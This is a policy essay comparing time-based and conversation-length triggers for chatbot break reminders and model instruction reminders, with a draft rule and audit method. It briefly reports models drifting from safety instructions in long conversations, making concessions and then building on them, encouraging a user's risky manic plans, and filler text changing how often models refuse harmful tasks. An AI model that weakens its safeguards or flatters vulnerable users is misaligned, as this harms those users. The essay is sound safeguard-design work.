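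- The marathon user spends ten hours of one day in a single text chat, increasingly sure of having made a great discovery. The context reaches 64,000 tokens.
- The short-chat user has twelve 15-minute chats in an evening after cancelling plans with friends. No context exceeds 1,600 tokens.
- The book user pastes in a 90,000-word novel, asks for a summary and leaves after five minutes. The context is 120,000 tokens.
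- The nightly user spends ten minutes every night for six months in the same conversation, talking about a marriage instead of talking to the other person in it. The context passes 50,000 tokens on night 47.

For the test, assume that the thresholds are again 50,000 tokens and two hours a day. Assume also that the marathon and nightly users each need a safeguard for themselves and one for the model, the short-chat user needs only the user safeguard, and the book user needs neither. Five safeguards should therefore appear and three should not.

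A miss is a safeguard that never activates or activates more than an hour late. A false alarm is a safeguard that activates for a user or model that doesn't need it. A rule with a single trigger activates both safeguards at once and repeats them each time the same amount of time or text passes. These assumptions are meant for testing the logic of the rules and don't estimate how common each kind of user is.

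### One count for both

A daily time rule is the simplest option. *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design* (Sofi, 2026) describes the two-hour reminder in China's draft rules as "a timing trigger that doesn't require analyzing message content". The same threshold can apply to every product, whatever its model or language, and an inspector can check it with a stopwatch. The rule also catches some long conversations, since typing for ten hours in one chat produces a lot of text.

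Sofi doesn't want time to be the only trigger and also supports a duty of care when a product detects crisis language. Some US senators come closer to treating time and length as one problem. The Senate Commerce Committee's summary of a bill on children's use of chatbots, *CHATBOT Act* (2026), justifies "time and memory limits" only on the grounds that prolonged conversations increase the risk of "chatbot drift".

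In the test, the time rule reaches the marathon user after two hours. Its fourth reminder, at eight hours, also reaches the model shortly after the context passes 50,000 tokens. The rule triggers for the short-chat user, though the model doesn't need that reminder, and it correctly doesn't trigger for the book. But it misses the nightly user, because ten minutes a day never reaches two hours. If the count restarted with each new chat, the rule would miss the short-chat user as well.

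No company or lawmaker seems to defend length as the only trigger, but it has advantages. It measures the text that the model receives. It doesn't require an account, the user's age or a record of earlier visits, so it would work for someone who isn't logged in. A length rule would also apply mainly to extremely long conversations, and a few of these contain much of the text in the logs of people harmed by chatbots.

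The rule does worse on the test. It triggers almost six hours late for the marathon user, never triggers for the short-chat user, and needlessly suggests a break to the book user after five minutes. It does catch the nightly user on night 47, but it protects that person only by luck, because someone with the same habit who opened a new chat each night would never set it off.

### Two counts

With separate rules, each safeguard has its own clock and response. The user gets a break reminder after a certain number of hours, and the model gets an instruction reminder after a certain amount of text. A company can change one threshold for a new model and leave the other alone, but it has to choose a second threshold and check a second system.

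The *CHATBOT Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. Senate on 28 April, contains two such rules. A parent with a family account could limit how much time a child spends with a chatbot. A separate setting would let the parent choose the number of inputs, or the amount of time, after which the company must delete the child's earlier inputs from "any memory used by the artificial intelligence chatbot to generate outputs". The bill doesn't define memory. If the word includes the current conversation, a setting of 50 inputs would keep the child's side of the context from growing very long.

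According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, the committee approved the bill unanimously. As introduced, though, the memory rule has three weaknesses as a protection against weakening safeguards:

- It covers the child's inputs and personal data but doesn't mention the chatbot's own replies. A model that had already made concessions could still build on them.
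- Companies would have to set each control to its "most protective" level by default. For memory that presumably means keeping as little as possible, which would also delete a child's mention of suicide. For time, the most protective limit is literally zero minutes, and the bill gives no other number.
- For teenagers without a family account, the bill fixes the time limit at its default but leaves the memory setting off the list of fixed features.

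OpenAI also treats the two problems separately in its products. Its October 2025 post lists rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models and break reminders as different measures, although the rerouting depends on a conversation's topic, not its length.

In the test, separate rules leave one miss and one false alarm. The nightly user still gets no safeguard of their own, and the model gets an unnecessary reminder while summarising the novel. A hidden reminder there would do little harm unless it made the summary oddly cautious.

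A single rule could set off both responses whenever either count reaches its limit. Nobody seems to have proposed this for chatbots, but it suits anyone who thinks a missed safeguard is far worse than an unnecessary one. Nobody would have to decide whether a ten-hour conversation is dangerous because of its text or its duration. In the test, the rule misses nobody but produces all three possible false alarms.

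### Signs of risk instead of a count

Both clocks are indirect measures, so a product could instead look directly for suicidal statements, delusions or signs of dependence. It could then help someone who mentions suicide in their first message without interrupting a programmer who has been working for five hours. OpenAI's safety summaries already work this way, although the company also keeps its break reminders.

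Among policy writers, Ambrose comes close to this position. She would leave time limits to parents and supports protocols that refer users who show signs of suicidal thinking to crisis services.

A rule of this kind depends on how well its detector works. Sofi points out that people can phrase distress in ways a keyword filter misses, while "I'm dying of embarrassment" might set one off. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that some content had got past its blocks, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious it was. It also gave the example of a user who feels invincible after two nights without sleep and believes they can drive around the clock, which ChatGPT might have taken for play and encouraged with curious questions. The marathon user could easily sound like the user in that example.

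Even a very accurate detector would make many mistakes at ChatGPT's scale. Users sent 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 100,000 would raise 25,000 false alarms a day. A time rule also interrupts many people needlessly, but a suggestion to take a break is easier to dismiss than a suggestion that they seem suicidal.

Detection also reduces users' privacy. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) warns that companies may have to keep chat logs and draw sensitive conclusions about users, which might conflict with privacy law. It adds that California's SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods" for detecting suicidal thoughts but doesn't specify which methods qualify.

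A perfect detector would make no mistakes in the four-user test. If none of the users mentioned self-harm or harm to others, a detector that covered only those two topics, as OpenAI's safety summaries do, would fail to trigger any of the five safeguards. It might also react to a suicidal character in the pasted novel.

| Rule | Marathon chat | Many short chats | Pasted book | Nightly use | Misses (of 5) | False alarms (of 3) |
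|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | Both safeguards arrive | User's arrives; model's unnecessary | Nothing happens | Both missed | 2 | 1 |
| Length only | Model's arrives; user's far too late | User's missed | Both unnecessary | Both arrive | 2 | 2 |
| Two separate rules | Both arrive | User's arrives | Model's unnecessary | Model's arrives; user's missed | 1 | 1 |
| Either count | Both arrive | User's arrives; model's unnecessary | Both unnecessary | Both arrive | 0 | 3 |
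| Signs of risk | Depends on the detector | Depends on the detector | Depends on the detector | Depends on the detector | 0 to 5 | 0 to 3 |

The either-count rule produces one fewer miss than separate rules but two more false alarms, so it looks better to anyone who considers a miss more than twice as bad as a false alarm. However, the extra case it catches is the nightly user, and it catches them only because they never open a new chat. If they opened one every night, the either-count rule would miss them too.

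That change would also help the time rule. The nightly user's model would no longer need a reminder, so the time rule would have one miss and one false alarm, the same as two separate rules. The time rule's main weakness is conversations that grow over many days. A regulator who thought these were rare, or that new models handle them well, could reasonably settle for the time rule alone.

### Objections to counting

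A token limit would mean different things for different models and languages, and few users know what a token is. These are good reasons not to write a number of tokens into law or show users a token counter. They matter less for a safeguard aimed at the model, which the user may never see. A rule can also count messages, which anyone can check on the screen. A pasted book barely raises the message count, which helps when measuring a user's exposure but is a fault when tracking model degradation, because filler text alone changed how often some models refused harmful tasks.

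To time someone across conversations, a company has to keep a record of when they used the chatbot. It doesn't have to keep what they said, so this is much less intrusive than looking for signs of risk. Some companies already use such records. Ambrose notes that ChatGPT's age prediction draws on the times of day when a user is active.

Her stronger point is that children can get round a time limit by using a second account, a parent's or friend's account, or another company's chatbot. A timer on the phone or computer would catch more of this, though not use on someone else's device. The problem is worse for hard limits than for reminders, because children have less reason to evade a reminder.

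Both kinds of rule carry some legal risk in the United States. Ambrose expects First Amendment challenges to time limits because the limits restrict access to speech. Sofi sees a similar risk for rules that dictate how a chatbot must respond to particular content. An instruction reminder triggered by length would avoid the first problem, since it doesn't stop anyone from reading or writing anything. Whether it would avoid the second might depend on how much of its wording the law dictated.

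Fixed thresholds also go out of date. The Decoder reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o, so a message limit chosen for the older model could have been far too strict for the newer one. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* objects that the bill would freeze product design on the day it became law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 1119 reproduces a related objection from TechNet, an industry group, that fixed time limits replace the company's own risk assessment, which is supposed to fit the safeguards to each product.

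A law can answer this objection for conversation length by setting the floor and the test and letting each company find the number. The objection is weaker against time limits, because a 14-year-old has the same number of hours in the evening whichever model they use. But testing a model can't determine the time limit, T*, so someone has to choose it and be willing to change it.

If developers could keep models equally safe at every conversation length, the length rule would be unnecessary. A threshold based on testing allows for this, because a model that never fell below the safety floor would never trigger it. Testing would have to continue, since a new model or a change to compaction could make safety decline with length again.

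The time rule would still have a purpose. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment grew even though every chat was short. A chatbot that didn't seek a relationship might need fewer reminders about time, but it could still take up hours someone would have spent asleep or with friends.

### What aviation counts

Airlines have a similar problem, since aircraft and crews suffer different kinds of fatigue. Engineers limit airframes by flight hours and by cycles (one take-off and landing). Pressurising the cabin strains the fuselage on every flight, whether it lasts twenty minutes or ten hours.

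The Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost part of its cabin roof in 1988, killing a flight attendant, had flown about 35,500 hours. But it had made nearly 90,000 flights, mostly short trips between the Hawaiian islands, so its hours were a poor measure of the strain on its fuselage.

Regulators count duty time for crews. A pilot on a US passenger airline must have ten hours of rest before going on duty and may not fly more than 100 hours in any 28 days. Changing to a newer aircraft doesn't relieve a pilot's fatigue, and the pilot's rest doesn't repair a worn fuselage.

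An airframe reaches its limit at a set number of flight hours or flight cycles, whichever comes first. This rule makes sense because both counts concern the same structure and lead to the same response, which is to inspect or retire it. In a chatbot, the token count concerns the model while hours of use concern the person, and the two need different responses.

The 28-day limit is also a useful example to follow because it restricts pilots who fly an acceptable amount each day but on too many days, which is roughly the nightly user's situation.

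The comparison fails in an important way because metal fatigue stays with an aircraft for life, whereas a model starts afresh in every new conversation. Engineers can also load a test fuselage until it cracks and use the result to set limits. Similar tests are possible on a model but not on a person, so a limit on hours of chatbot use will rest on weaker evidence than a limit on an airframe.

### A draft rule in two parts

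The following draft keeps the counts separate and adds a monthly one for people like the nightly user.

1. Conversation length. The provider counts the messages in each conversation, including any that compaction has removed. Before it releases a model, or changes how the product handles context, it measures the safe-response rate at 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 messages. The threshold is the last length tested before the rate first drops below 90%, or 800 messages if it never does. At the threshold and after every compaction, the provider restates the safety instructions to the model or moves the conversation to a safer one, and repeats this as often as its tests show to be necessary. Only a new conversation resets the count.

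2. Time of use. The provider adds up each user's active minutes across all its chatbots and conversations, leaving out pauses of more than ten minutes. After two hours in a day, it suggests a break. The daily total resets at 4 a.m. If someone has used the chatbot on more than 20 of the past 28 days, the provider shows them their total time once a month and offers to set a limit. If the user seems to be in crisis, help with that comes first and the reminder waits.

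The 90% floor and the two-hour mark are placeholders. A regulator might set a higher floor for self-harm than for bad medical advice, and lawmakers will probably want a lower time threshold for children, with a limit that parents control. The count resets at 4 a.m. because a midnight reset would split a late night of use across two days, making each day's total look harmless.

If a model falls below the floor at ten messages, no length trigger can solve the problem, and the provider should fix the model before release. The monthly notice is deliberately mild because most daily chatbot users may be fine.

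Suppose the tests put the length threshold at 400 messages. Under the draft, the marathon user gets a break reminder after two hours, and the model gets its first instruction reminder after three hours and 20 minutes. The short-chat user gets a break reminder, but the model gets no reminder because each chat has only about 30 messages. The pasted novel triggers no reminders or notices. The nightly user's conversation reaches 400 messages on night 20, and the first monthly notice arrives a day later.

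It isn't surprising that the rule works cleanly for these four users, because their cases shaped it. But a programmer who spends five hours on one bug would get two unnecessary break reminders, and the model would get at least one unnecessary instruction reminder. Someone who writes in their first message that they want to die would trigger neither reminder. The draft rule therefore has to work alongside a crisis response based on what the user says, not in place of one.

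### How an auditor would test it

For the length rule, the auditor needs a private set of test conversations that the company can't train on. They should cover many situations and include both ordinary and distressed users, and each should have versions of different lengths that end with the same message. The auditor should run them in the product, with the product's own instructions and with memory switched on, because results from a developer interface may not apply to it.

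With 400 conversations at each length, 29 or fewer unsafe replies would show, at the usual 5% significance level, that the safe-response rate is above 90%. A model with a true rate of 95% would pass about 98% of the time at any one length. Running 400 conversations at each length is demanding, given that DelusionEval's measure of self-harm used 40 stretches from six people, but software can run most of the test, with human raters checking a sample of the verdicts.

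Next the auditor would switch on the company's response and repeat the tests beyond the threshold. If instruction reminders don't bring the rate back above 90%, the company has to send them more often or do something else. Compaction needs a separate test. The auditor could mention suicidal thoughts early in a conversation, add enough text to force a summary, and then ask a question that is dangerous only in light of the earlier message.

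The time rule is much easier to check, and no one has to judge a reply. Scripted accounts could have six 50-minute chats in a day, switch between a phone and a laptop, change characters, chat past midnight or leave the app open without typing. The auditor knows in advance the minute each reminder should appear. This test can show whether reminders arrive on time, but not whether they help the user.

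Lawmakers are already considering similar audits. As it stood in July 2026, California's SB 1119 would require chatbot companies to undergo independent audits every year, starting 180 days after the state's attorney general adopts audit rules. The Office of Senator Curtis' *SAFE KIDS ACT* (2026) describes a federal proposal that would also require annual independent child-safety audits. Neither description mentions tests at different conversation lengths.

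Companies have resisted audits before. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an early draft of SB 243 required third-party audits, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed. TechNet argues that outside audits are expensive, expose confidential information and don't necessarily make products safer than internal testing does. A group representing startups adds that the costs would burden small companies most.

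The cost objection is fair, but a small company that builds on another developer's model could start from that developer's results and retest only what its own instructions and memory affect. The case for internal testing is weaker, because outsiders can't use the figures OpenAI has published for long conversations to set or check a threshold.
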